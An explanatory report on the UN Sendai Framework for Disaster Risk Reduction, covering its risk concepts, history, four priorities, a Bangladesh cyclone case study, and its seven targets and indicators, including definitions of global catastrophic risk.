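# The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction and its use for global catastrophic risk

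## What disaster risk is and how the Sendai Framework came about

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030 is an international agreement on how countries should reduce the harm from floods, earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and other hazards. UN member states adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It is voluntary and contains four priorities for action and seven global targets. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in Geneva, helps countries carry it out and reviews their progress.

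The Framework draws mostly on experience with disasters that strike one region or a few countries. In recent years, some researchers and UN officials have asked whether it could also be used for rare catastrophes that would strike the whole world, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. The answer depends a good deal on the Framework's approach, which starts from a particular idea of risk.

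### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

The vocabulary that the United Nations adopted in February 2017 to go with the Framework defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A disaster is a serious disruption of the way a community or society functions. A flood, which people ordinarily call a disaster, is a hazard under these definitions. It can cause a disaster only if people, houses and infrastructure are in a place it can reach, which is called exposure. Vulnerability is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more likely to suffer harm. Capacity is the strengths and resources a community can use to manage and reduce the risk.

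Disaster risk is the potential loss of life, injury or damage over a given period. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) describes it as "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The definition does not specify the function, but simple multiplication illustrates the idea.

Two hypothetical towns lie on the same river, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of a flood of the same depth. In Town A, 10,000 people live on the flood plain in single-storey mud-brick houses, and nobody warns them of floods. Town B has kept most building off the flood plain, so only 2,000 people live on it, in concrete-framed houses with upper floors. It also has a river gauge, sirens and a well-practised evacuation.

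| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the flood in a year (hazard) | 2% | 2% |
| People living on the flood plain (exposure) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share still there when the water arrives (capacity) | 100% | 20% |
| Share of those people who die (vulnerability) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if the flood comes | 200 | 2 |
| Average deaths per year | 4 | 0.04 |

The risk in Town A is a hundred times the risk in Town B, and none of the difference comes from the river. Exposure contributes a factor of five, capacity another five and vulnerability four. An increase in exposure alone can also raise the risk. If Town B lets 8,000 more people settle on the flood plain, the toll rises from two to ten, even though the houses are as sturdy as before and the sirens still work.

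A real assessment would repeat the calculation for floods of many depths and count injuries and damage as well as deaths. Town A's average of four deaths a year can also mislead, because the town loses nobody for decades and then 200 people in one night.

Resilience is a broader term that the table does not capture. It is the ability of a community or system to resist and absorb the effects of a hazard and recover from them in good time, while keeping its essential structures and functions. If Town B's clinic and waterworks are running again within a week and Town A's are still closed a year later, Town B is more resilient, regardless of how many people died in each town. The 2017 vocabulary added adapting and transforming to the abilities listed in the Framework's 2015 text.

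### Managing disasters and managing disaster risk

The UN defines disaster management as preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters. Disaster risk management starts earlier, with the conditions that would turn a hazard into a disaster. If the mayor of Town A buys boats and tents, that is disaster management, while refusing a permit to build on the flood plain is disaster risk management, even when no flood is forecast.

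This work falls into three kinds, depending on whether the risk is new, existing or residual. Prospective management keeps new risk from arising, for example through land-use planning. Corrective management removes or reduces existing risk, for example by strengthening a hospital or moving houses. Compensatory management deals with residual risk, which is what remains after the other two (in Town B, the two deaths). It includes emergency services, insurance, contingency funds and social safety nets. Nearly all of the older practice of disaster management is compensatory, so the newer idea adds to emergency work rather than replacing it. Disaster risk reduction is the policy aim of all these activities.

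Under the UN's definitions, how much residual risk is "acceptable" to a society depends on social, economic, political and cultural conditions as well as on engineering. Two towns with the same figures could reasonably disagree about whether preventing two deaths in a rare flood justifies the cost of moving another street.

### From the International Decade to the Hyogo Framework

The UN took some 25 years to settle on this way of thinking. In the UN General Assembly's *International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction* (1989), member states proclaimed a decade of joint work beginning on 1 January 1990, under a title that still described disasters as natural. According to PreventionWeb's *International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction*, a page on UNDRR's information site, the decade was meant to reduce the loss of life, damage and disruption that natural disasters cause, above all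 in developing countries.

Halfway through the decade, in May 1994, governments met in Yokohama for the first world conference on disaster reduction. They adopted the Yokohama Strategy, which set out ten principles and a plan of action. The first principle was about risk assessment, and others stated that prevention and preparedness reduce the need for relief, that sound design and patterns of development can lower vulnerability, and that each country bears the primary responsibility for protecting its own people. After the decade ended in 1999, the UN continued the work under an International Strategy for Disaster Reduction. UNDRR's *The Strategy for Disaster Reduction* explains that the office serves as that strategy's secretariat. The office's short name was UNISDR until 2019.

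The second world conference opened in Kobe, in Japan's Hyogo Prefecture, on 18 January 2005. Ten years and a day had passed since the earthquake that devastated the city, and barely three weeks since the Indian Ocean tsunami. The delegates had before them a review of the Yokohama Strategy, which found gaps in five areas, along with a scarcity of money from development budgets for reducing risk. According to the United Nations' *Report of the World Conference on Disaster Reduction* (2005), they turned the five areas almost one for one into the priorities of a new ten-year plan, the Hyogo Framework for Action 2005–2015:

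1. Make disaster risk reduction a national and local priority with strong institutions behind it.
2. Find out what the disaster risks are, keep watch on them and give better early warning.
3. Draw on research, new ideas and teaching to make safety and resilience part of the culture.
4. Reduce the underlying risk factors.
5. Strengthen preparedness for effective response.

PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* puts the number of governments behind the Hyogo Framework at 168.

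### What Hyogo left undone

Ten years later, governments assessed the Hyogo plan in the preamble to its successor, the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015). They credited it with raising awareness and political commitment, and noted that deaths from some hazards had fallen. But over the same ten years, disasters had killed more than 700,000 people, left about 23 million homeless and cost more than $1.3 trillion.

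The preamble also states that in every country, exposure had grown faster than vulnerability had shrunk. For example, suppose Town A reinforces its houses so that a flood kills 1 per cent of the people exposed to it instead of 2, while the population of the flood plain grows from 10,000 to 30,000. The town has halved its vulnerability, but the same flood now kills 300 people instead of 200.

Governments listed four gaps in Hyogo:

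- It had done too little about the underlying risk factors.
- Its goals and priorities needed better formulation.
- Resilience still needed fostering at every level.
- The means to carry the plan out were inadequate.

The item about underlying factors is the most telling because it had been raised before. Reviewers identified it as a gap in the Yokohama Strategy in 2005, and the Hyogo Framework made it a priority in response, but it was listed again in 2015. The preamble's examples of these factors include poverty and inequality, climate change, rapid unplanned urbanisation, poor land management and weak institutions. A civil-protection agency controls almost none of these, which probably helps explain why two successive plans made so little progress on them.

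Hyogo's intended outcome was a substantial reduction of disaster losses, while Sendai's is a substantial reduction of "disaster risk and losses". Sendai also aims to prevent new risk as well as reduce existing risk. The addition of risk is important because Town A, for example, has about an 82 per cent chance of avoiding its flood in any given ten years. A government that looked only at losses would then record no flood losses for the decade even though the risk had not changed, and this is more likely to happen with rarer hazards.

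### Adoption, legal status and the role of UNDRR

Governments adopted the Sendai Framework at the Third UN World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction, held in Sendai, Japan, from 14 to 18 March 2015. The city is in Miyagi Prefecture, which was still recovering from the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The UN General Assembly endorsed the framework on 3 June 2015.

Neither step made the framework a treaty. The Asian Development Bank's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* classes it as a "voluntary and non-binding international instrument", and PreventionWeb also describes it as a non-binding agreement. A government that ignores the framework breaks no legal obligation under it, and other governments gain no right to penalise that government. Under the framework, action should take national circumstances into account and be consistent with domestic law, and each state has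 the primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk.

UNDRR's *Implementing the Sendai Framework* describes the office as the UN's lead agency for coordinating disaster risk reduction, with five regional offices. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, it prepares periodic reviews of progress, helps to develop indicators, writes practical guidance and supports countries in drawing up national plans. It also convenes the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, a recurring international forum, and keeps a public registry of commitments by companies, charities and other groups. None of these tasks lets UNDRR inspect a country or compel it to report.

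### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The UN's largest category of disaster is the "large-scale disaster", which affects a society and requires national or international assistance. A separate research field, which developed among philosophers and scientists worried about nuclear weapons and other new technologies, studies events that could leave nobody able to help. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) draw on both fields in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing published by UNDRR. They define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of a widespread disaster beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. Such a disaster could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter humanity's future, but recovery would be possible. They define an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse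 of society worldwide.

Stauffer and colleagues put the COVID-19 death toll at 6 to 20 million, which they round to about 0.1 per cent of humanity, and conclude that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times as large. With a world population of about 8 billion, the toll is between 0.08 and 0.25 per cent. A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of humanity, or 800 million people, would be about 40 to 130 times as large, so "at least 100 times" is an overstatement at the higher death toll. On either figure, COVID-19 fell far below the 10 per cent threshold. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million dead, killed 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, according to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned as groundwork for the briefing.

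Nobody has offered much of a reason for the 10 per cent figure, which the briefing describes as arbitrary, a shorthand for the kind of event its users mean. Sundaram and Mani trace it to a 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues for the Global Challenges Foundation. An earlier definition, by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, used 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, and COVID-19 could well count as a global catastrophe under it. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed a loss of at least 25 per cent of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, within years or decades. They wanted a threshold that no event in history had reached, and thought the Black Death might already have met the 10 per cent one.

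A threshold of 25 per cent may not achieve that. Sundaram and Mani write that the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which would mean the higher threshold has a precedent too. Their figure is probably too high, since estimates of that size usually refer to Europe alone, but no count from the fourteenth century is reliable enough to settle the matter.

Critics of the 10 per cent definition raise problems that changing the percentage would not fix. The definition gives no period over which to count the deaths, so it is unclear whether a disease that killed 800 million people over sixty years would qualify. It also leaves out social and ecological damage that could lead to a later collapse. In 2014, Baum and Handoh proposed defining a global catastrophe without a death count, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a significantly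 worse state. This is close to the UN's definition of a disaster, but applied to the whole world instead of a community. It is harder to use because nobody knows in advance where the limit of that resilience lies.

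## The four priorities and who is responsible for them

The Sendai Framework has 50 numbered paragraphs. In the text that the UN General Assembly endorsed, governments first set out the result they want (paragraph 16), then a goal that leads to it (17), seven targets for measuring progress (18) and thirteen guiding principles (19). The practical part is in paragraphs 20 to 34, which list activities under four priorities:

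1. Understanding disaster risk.
2. Strengthening disaster risk governance.
3. Investing in disaster risk reduction for resilience.
4. Enhancing preparedness for response, and to "Build Back Better" in recovery.

The remaining paragraphs deal with the roles of business, scientists and others outside government, with support for developing countries and with follow-up.

### How the parts fit together

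The framework's intended outcome is to reduce disaster risk and losses in lives, livelihoods and health, and in economic, physical, social, cultural and environmental assets, by 2030. Its goal is to do this through measures that lower exposure and vulnerability, improve preparedness and so strengthen resilience. Paragraph 17 lists eleven kinds of measure, including structural, legal, cultural and educational ones, but does not mention making the hazards themselves rarer or weaker.

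Under the guiding principles, a country should consider all its hazards together and base its decisions on open data, with separate figures by sex, age and disability (19(g)). It should also invest early in addressing the underlying causes of risk, because this is more cost-effective than relying mainly on response and recovery (19(j)). Even when the causes of a risk are global, people need to understand its local characteristics before they choose a remedy (19(i)).

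The framework groups the tasks for reaching its goal under four priorities. Priority 1 covers measuring hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and Priority 2 covers the institutions that act on those measurements. Most of the work under Priority 3 lowers exposure and vulnerability in advance, while Priority 4 mainly builds capacity for disasters that still happen. Each priority has one list of activities for the national and local levels and another for the global and regional levels. The eight lists contain 91 items, of which 59 are for the national and local levels.

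### Priority 1: data, maps and loss records

Under paragraph 24(d), countries should systematically evaluate, record, share and publicly account for their disaster losses. After a flood in Town A, for example, officials would publish the number of dead and the homes, clinics and farmland lost. They would also record how deep the water was and how many people lived in its path. After enough floods, the town could compare its estimate of four deaths a year with the recorded average.

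Countries should also draw up risk maps, keep them up to date and give them to decision-makers, the public and the communities at risk (24(c)). Information on hazards, exposure, vulnerability and losses should be freely available if it is "non-sensitive" (24(e)). The Framework uses that term seven times but never defines it, and each government alone decides what is sensitive. A map of the hospitals that would flood is useful to patients and ambulance crews, but a government might consider it sensitive because it could also help an attacker or lower property prices.

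Work at the global and regional levels is mostly meant to make national figures comparable and fill gaps in them. Countries and international bodies should develop common methods for recording losses and modelling risk (25(a)), prepare regional risk maps that take account of climate change (25(b)) and share satellite and other earth observations (25(c)).

### Priority 2: laws, platforms and reviews

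Countries should adopt national and local strategies for disaster risk reduction, with targets, indicators and time frames (27(a)). Their laws should define what the public and private sectors must each do (27(a)). They should also set up mechanisms and incentives to make people comply with existing rules on land use, construction and safety (27(d)). Governments should report publicly on their plans and promote scrutiny of those reports, including by members of parliament (27(e)).

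Paragraph 27(g) covers national platforms and national focal points. A platform is a standing forum that brings together ministries, business and civil society, and a focal point is the designated contact for implementing the Framework. Platforms are needed because no single ministry controls disaster risk. In Town A, one department might run the river gauge, another issue building permits and a third manage the clinic. The platform should identify risks that cut across departments, share data, coordinate reports and contribute to plans, and its responsibilities should have a basis in law. These are coordinating tasks, and they do not give a platform the power to overrule a ministry that wants to build on the flood plain.

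Internationally, countries should agree on regional strategies (28(a)) and cooperate on shared river basins and coastlines (28(d)). They should also take part in the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction and its regional counterparts, where governments and others periodically assess progress, exchange knowledge and form partnerships (28(c)). The results can feed into wider UN reviews (paragraph 49).

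Peer review, in which officials and experts from one country examine another's disaster policies, is the closest the Framework comes to outside inspection. Paragraph 28(e) limits the practice to "voluntary and self-initiated peer reviews among interested States", so a government that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

### Priority 3: budgets, buildings and insurance

Governments should allocate the money and logistics that their strategies need, at every level of administration (30(a)). The Framework does not specify an amount or a share of the budget. Much of the money would go into structures, especially schools and hospitals, which governments should build well from the start, retrofit where necessary and maintain (30(c)). Countries should also consider disaster risk in land-use planning (30(f)).

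Under paragraph 30(h), countries should revise their building codes to suit local conditions, particularly in informal settlements, and strengthen their ability to enforce them. A code written for builders who have an engineer and a supply of steel does little for a family that builds its own house from whatever materials it can afford.

Insurance and other forms of risk transfer (30(b)) limit the financial losses from a disaster rather than the physical damage. A government or household pays a premium, and the insurer bears part of the cost if a disaster occurs, which can prevent a flood from leading to bankruptcy. Social safety nets (30(j)) serve a similar purpose for people who cannot afford insurance.

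The global and regional list includes working with international lenders and businesses on risk transfer (31(b)), anticipating the economic effects of disasters (31(d)) and helping countries carry out the International Health Regulations (31(e)), which are the World Health Organization's rules on the international spread of disease.

### Priority 4: warnings, drills and rebuilding

Early warning is the main item under Priority 4. Under paragraph 33(b), countries should invest in forecasting, monitoring and emergency communications that cover many hazards, develop them with the people who will use them, and promote simple, cheap equipment. Other items cover regular evacuation drills (33(h)), stocks of relief materials (33(d)) and a register of deaths caused by disasters (33(n)).

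"Building back better" means using reconstruction to reduce risk. The phrase came into use during the recovery from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If a town replaces its mud-brick houses with identical ones after a flood, it recreates the old risk. It could instead build stronger houses, or move public buildings out of the water's reach (33(l)). Planning for reconstruction has to start before the disaster, since homeless families cannot wait several years for a new land-use plan.

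Governments should also prepare to help one another when a disaster exceeds one country's ability to cope (34(a)). They should develop regional warning systems (34(c)), hold joint exercises (34(f)) and agree in advance how to share equipment and personnel (34(g)).

### How the Framework divides responsibility

The state has primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk (19(a)), which central government shares with other authorities, sectors and stakeholders (19(b)). Both the executive and the legislature should take part (19(e)). Local authorities and communities should receive resources, incentives and decision-making responsibilities, "as appropriate" (19(f)).

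Paragraph 36 lists what states should encourage others to do. Businesses should account for disaster risk in their investments and continuity plans, and researchers should study risk factors and scenarios, including emerging risks in the medium and long term. The media should spread accurate information and support warning systems, and voluntary groups should contribute local knowledge and help carry out plans. Any commitments these groups make should be specific and have a deadline (37). Development banks should consider the four priorities when they lend to developing countries (48(d)).

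The Framework lists national and local activities together, so it rarely makes clear which of the 59 items are the responsibility of national government and which of local government. For example, a national parliament may write the building code, while city inspectors have to reject unsafe plans. If the city cannot afford inspectors, each level of government can blame the other, and the Framework does not settle who is at fault. Countries have to settle that in their own laws, which is one reason the legal work under Priority 2 is important.

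### What "as appropriate" costs

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs 43 times in the Framework, 28 of them in the paragraphs on the priorities. It is sometimes harmless, as in the item about relief supplies that suit local needs. A voluntary plan for countries with very different budgets and hazards also needs some flexibility, since a landlocked country, for example, does not need tsunami sirens.

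The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the Framework more where it qualifies the duty itself. It is attached to the statements that governments should release risk data, allocate money and report on their plans. A government that keeps its flood data secret can therefore reply that releasing the data was not appropriate, and the Framework provides no test for whether that is true and no one to decide.

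Three of the most concrete items do not contain the phrase "as appropriate": national and local strategies (27(b)), platforms and focal points (27(g)) and early warning (33(b)). Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a country has carried them out, for example by looking for a published strategy. But the qualification still applies to these three, because under paragraph 21 states should implement all the listed activities "as appropriate", in line with their capacities and national laws.

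Other wording has a similar effect. Of the 91 items, 38 begin with "promote" or "encourage", and a government could claim to have promoted something after doing very little, such as printing a leaflet. The item on moving settlements out of danger (27(k)) omits "as appropriate" but includes "where applicable", "where possible" and "subject to national law".

States have some binding duties from other sources. Aronsson-Storrier points out in *Exploring the Foundations* that established rules and principles of international law underpin disaster risk reduction, even though the international instruments on disaster risk reduction are non-binding. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has ruled that a state's failure to take preventive measures against a known hazard can violate the right to life.

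A treaty may add to these duties. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, governments will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to negotiate a binding agreement on protecting people in disasters. UNDRR's *From commitment to negotiation* explains that Article 9 of the draft would require states to take measures such as legislation, risk assessments, loss records and early warning. These would be "obligations of conduct, not of results", so a state that had taken the required measures would not break the treaty just because many people died. The draft requires "appropriate measures", so arguments over what counts as appropriate would probably continue, but they would now concern a legal duty.

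### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has worked on all four priorities for cyclones, in most cases since long before 2015. Its experience therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the Sendai Framework, but it shows what the listed measures look like in practice.

Bangladesh lies on a low, crowded delta at the head of the Bay of Bengal. The main cause of death in cyclones there is the storm surge, a rise in the sea that the cyclone drives inland. Estimates of deaths in the 1970 cyclone range from 300,000, in the World Bank's *Climate Finance Protects the Vulnerable* (2020), to more than 500,000, in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues.

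| Cyclone | Category (1 to 5) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, Bhola | 3 | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| 1991, Gorky | 4 or 5 | about 139,000 |
| 2007, Sidr | 4 | 3,400 to 4,200 |

*Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* is the source for the 1970 category and the 1991 death toll. It puts the 1991 storm in Category 5, but other researchers put it in Category 4, the same as Sidr. The 1991 toll may also be too high, because a recount on the island of Kutubdia found about 9,800 deaths, not the 19,133 the government had reported. Even if the national toll was only half the official one, Sidr killed less than a tenth as many people.

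Cyclone Amphan killed about 20 people in Bangladesh in 2020, according to the World Bank, but it is a less useful comparison because it came ashore in India.

**Priority 1.** The Storm Warning Centre in Dhaka uses national and international data to forecast cyclones. Bangladesh has been less thorough in using risk maps. It has a digital map of its hazards, but *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the volunteer programme that warns coastal villages had not built the map into its planning by 2022. Loss estimates for 1970 also vary widely because there are no reliable records.

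**Priority 2.** The government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society set up that programme, the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, in the early 1970s. It has 76,000 volunteers in 3,801 village units, each with ten women and ten men. In 1992 there was one woman for every six men. A national committee chaired by the prime minister receives the forecasts and includes representatives of the programme. Responsibility therefore runs from the prime minister through the Red Crescent Society to village volunteers.

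**Priority 3.** After cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed around 20,000 people, the government built 132 two-storey council offices with shelters on the upper floor, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. Many more shelters followed, but by 2007 river erosion and neglect had left 1,576 of the 3,976 built by the mid-1990s damaged or empty. This helps to explain why the Framework mentions "a culture of maintenance".

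Foreign lenders have since paid for much of the work. The World Bank's *Building Coastal Resilience to Protect Lives and Livelihoods in Bangladesh* (2021) lists $375 million for shelters and $400 million for embankments. According to the World Bank's 2022 update, the embankment money covers only the first phase of a programme for 139 polders, which are areas of low land enclosed by a total of 6,000 km of embankments.

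**Priority 4.** The government began issuing warnings five days before Cyclone Sidr and ordered people to evacuate about 27 hours before landfall. Volunteers went from house to house and used megaphones, although some of the megaphones had no working batteries. After the cyclone, the government started building 2,000 more shelters. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck during the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities added 10,500 temporary shelters to the existing 4,171 so that evacuees could keep apart.

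### Why fewer people died

The usual explanation for the fall is better shelters, warnings and evacuation, as in *Improving Lead Time for Tropical Cyclone Forecasting* from GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund that the World Bank manages. The evidence for warnings and sturdy buildings is fairly good, but evacuation explains less of the fall than one might expect.

*Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) reports a survey of 257 heads of household in 13 villages in the four worst-hit districts, about three months after Cyclone Sidr. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent had heard the warnings, compared with about 60 per cent in a survey after the 1991 cyclone. But only 33 per cent of households had evacuated, compared with 30.5 per cent in 1991.

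A rough calculation suggests that the difference in evacuation explains little of the fall in deaths. If everyone who left survived and those who stayed faced the same danger in both storms, the drop in the share of households that stayed, from 69.5 to 67 per cent, would have reduced deaths by about 4 per cent. Using the government's estimate that 40 per cent of coastal residents evacuated before Sidr, the reduction would be about 14 per cent. The official death toll fell by more than 97 per cent between 1991 and 2007. The comparison is imprecise because the two surveys covered different parts of the coast and Paul counted a household as evacuated if any member had left. Still, unless the later storm was less deadly, most of the improvement seems to have been among people who did not evacuate.

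Sturdy buildings probably account for part of it. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* reports on a survey of 1,123 people in 45 housing clusters. Nearly 22 per cent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who sheltered in one survived. The survey was not random, and people who reached such buildings may have lived closer to them or been fitter, but the difference is very large. Death rates were also particularly high among women over 40 (31 per cent) and children under ten (26 per cent), which a single total would not have shown.

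Such buildings can be private houses as well as public shelters. Paul found that the richest households were the least likely to evacuate (14 per cent did) because they trusted their houses to withstand the storm, and that they often took in neighbours. Rising income can therefore save lives without any disaster programme. *Factors of cyclone disaster deaths in coastal Bangladesh*, based on interviews with 362 coastal residents, also found that houses had become stronger.

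International data support this. *Understanding the adaptation deficit* (2015) uses the insurer Munich Re's disaster database to identify two effects of income on protection from cyclones and floods. People in richer countries demand more safety, and better infrastructure and institutions make each protective measure more effective. The second effect varies considerably between countries and is weaker where governments spend less, incomes are more unequal or governance is bad, so growth alone does not guarantee safety.

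Char Khali, a village in Paul's survey, had a public shelter at its centre, but nobody warned the residents and nobody used it. Sidr killed 74 of the 1,043 people there. Paul thinks a warning would probably have saved most of those who died.

That is a death rate of 7 per cent, about a third of the rate among people outside sturdy buildings in the 1991 survey. Better houses could explain the difference, as could differences between the storms. Sidr came ashore beside the Sundarbans, a huge mangrove forest, which Haque, Hashizume and colleagues credit with protecting the south-west of the country. The hour of landfall and the duration of the surge may also have helped. The same researchers attribute the fall in deaths to warnings, shelters, embankments and public awareness, but acknowledge "no scientific evidence regarding the precise impact" of the last three.

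Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008, six months after Sidr struck Bangladesh, and left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead. International forecasters had warned of the storm several days earlier, but the warnings did not reach people effectively and the authorities had done little planning. *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), attributes Bangladesh's success to capable and accountable institutions and contrasts it with Myanmar's failure. The two storms differed, so the contrast is not proof, but such a large gap in deaths is hard to explain without the difference in preparation.

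Nargis and the 1991 cyclone together caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009, according to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*. As in Town A, a decade with few deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Evacuation in Bangladesh still has obvious gaps. In Paul's survey, 52 per cent of households within a mile of a shelter evacuated, but only 8 per cent of those further away did. Nearly 17 per cent of those who had not evacuated said they had gone to a shelter and turned back, often because it was full. Others had stopped believing warnings after a false tsunami alarm two months earlier, and about 10 per cent had trusted an embankment to keep the water out.

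Other losses have not fallen as deaths have, since shelters cannot protect houses, boats or rice fields. Sidr destroyed more than 500,000 homes and cost about $1.7 billion, or 3 per cent of Bangladesh's GDP. *50 years of cyclone preparedness success in saving lives but not livelihood*, from the Dhaka research centre ICCCAD, makes the same point about livelihoods and property. Amphan killed few people in Bangladesh, but the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *The human cost of disaster displacement in Bangladesh* (2026) estimates the human cost of the displacement it caused at $184 million, the highest for any disaster there between 2008 and 2025.

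## The seven targets and how they are measured

Deaths from cyclones in Bangladesh have fallen much further than losses of houses, boats and crops, so how much progress the country has made depends on which losses are counted. Under the Sendai Framework, governments measure progress separately against seven global targets, labelled A to G, which cover deaths, people affected, economic loss, damage to infrastructure, strategies, foreign support and early warning. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the Sendai conference, *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015* (2015), notes that the Hyogo Framework had no specific targets.

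### What the targets ask for

The table keeps close to the wording that the UN General Assembly endorsed.

| Target | Aim | Baseline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Substantially reduce global disaster mortality: a lower average rate per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 | 2005–2015 | 2030 |
| B | Substantially reduce the number of people affected: a lower average figure per 100,000 in 2020–2030 | 2005–2015 | 2030 |
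| C | Reduce direct economic loss from disasters in relation to global GDP | None given | 2030 |
| D | Substantially reduce damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of basic services, including health and education | None given | 2030 |
| E | Substantially increase the number of countries that have national and local strategies for disaster risk reduction | None given | 2020 |
| F | Substantially enhance international cooperation with developing countries, through "adequate and sustainable support" for their own actions | None given | 2030 |
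| G | Substantially increase the availability of multi-hazard early warning systems and of risk information, and people's access to both | None given | 2030 |

Targets A to D concern outcomes, the losses themselves. Targets E and G concern outputs, the things that governments put in place, and Target F concerns an input, the support that developing countries receive. Target E probably has an early deadline because a strategy takes time to affect losses.

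A government largely controls whether it has a strategy, while its disaster death toll also depends on the weather. Outputs such as strategies are therefore a fairer test of effort, but they don't always do much good. For example, a simple count of Bangladesh's cyclone shelters in 2007 would have included the damaged and empty ones.

### Why most targets have no number

Six of the seven targets contain the word "substantially", and none contains a percentage. According to a UNISDR note, governments held informal consultations on targets and possible indicators in Geneva from October 2014 to January 2015. Japan and other countries proposed percentage goals. The Japan Times (2015), citing delegation sources, reported that Western countries including the United States rejected them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports that many countries demanded specific percentages, while others,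 mainly developed ones, preferred general wording.

The opponents' reasons are less clear. Timing was probably one of them, since governments were due to negotiate on development finance, the Sustainable Development Goals and climate change later in 2015. The Bulletin lists targets among the issues that overlapped with those talks, and the United States insisted that the Framework's provisions on finance and technology set no precedent for them. A fixed percentage for deaths is also open to a reasonable technical objection, because one great earthquake can wipe out a decade's gains.

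Countries disagreed over the money in target F. Rowling (2015), in *Ten things to know about the Sendai disaster risk reduction deal*, reports that vulnerable countries wanted the words "additional" and "predictable" and that wealthy governments opposed them. Climate Home News (2015) called the final phrase, "adequate and sustainable support", a lesser commitment than earlier drafts had contained. "Additional" would have meant money on top of existing aid. Without that word, a donor can relabel aid it already planned to give, such as funding for a road, as support for disaster risk reduction.

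The compromise kept the comparison periods for deaths and affected people, so it is clear which direction counts as progress, but not how much progress is enough. From a baseline of 2.11 deaths per 100,000, a government could call either a 10 per cent cut (to 1.90) or a 50 per cent cut (to 1.06) substantial. UNDRR's *Better data. Stronger decisions. Resilient communities* sorts the targets into "on track", "moderate progress" and "not on track", but the Framework contains no thresholds for those labels.

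### How governments agreed on 38 indicators

The Framework also left the details of measurement for later. A footnote to target B, for example, postponed the question of who counts as affected. In June 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group of experts nominated by governments. The group elected Wayne McCook of Jamaica as chair and met three times in Geneva between September 2015 and November 2016.

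The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) lists the 38 indicators the group agreed on: three for target A, five for B, six for C, eight for D, two for E, eight for F and six for G. Six of these combine other indicators. A-1, for instance, adds the dead (A-2) to the missing (A-3). The General Assembly endorsed the list on 2 February 2017.

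The experts wanted indicators that every member state could use, so they left out some that had a recognised method because too many countries did not collect the data. They encouraged governments to break down losses by income, sex, age and disability but did not require it, although attention to these factors is part of the Framework's principles. Governments may also use their own methods of calculation, and they decide which infrastructure and services to include under targets C and D. They should explain their choices in accompanying notes. As a result, a country's figures are easier to compare with its own earlier figures than with other countries' figures.

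Even this reduced list was demanding. *Sendai Targets and Indicators*, a set of slides from ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, summarises several studies which found that no country at the time had all the data needed for targets A to D.

Some of the indicators serve a second purpose. UNDRR's *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs and the Global Goal* matches them to 11 indicators of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's wider development targets for 2030. The number 11 is a little misleading, because the same measure can appear under the goals on poverty, cities and climate. There are only five different measures:

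- deaths, missing people and directly affected people
- direct economic loss
- damage to infrastructure and disruption of services
- national strategies
- local strategies

The development goals draw on seven of the 38 Sendai indicators, all from targets A to E. A government that cares mainly about those goals can therefore ignore the targets on foreign support and early warning. This may be one reason why, according to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*, 118 countries have reported on all of targets A to E but only 87 on all seven targets.

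### Deaths, affected people and direct economic loss

The definitions are easier to follow with a case. Suppose the flood in Town A finally comes, and officials have to report it.

**Deaths.** UNDRR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) defines a disaster death as the death of a person during the disaster or directly afterwards, as a direct result of the hazardous event. The 200 people who drown in Town A meet this definition. A missing person is someone whose whereabouts have been unknown since the flood, including anyone presumed dead whose body has not been found, provided there is an official report. Nobody should be counted as both dead and missing.

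A diabetic who dies six weeks after a flood because the clinic is still closed probably does not count as a disaster death, since the flood caused the death only indirectly. But the definition gives no time limit for "directly after", so two honest officials could record the same death differently.

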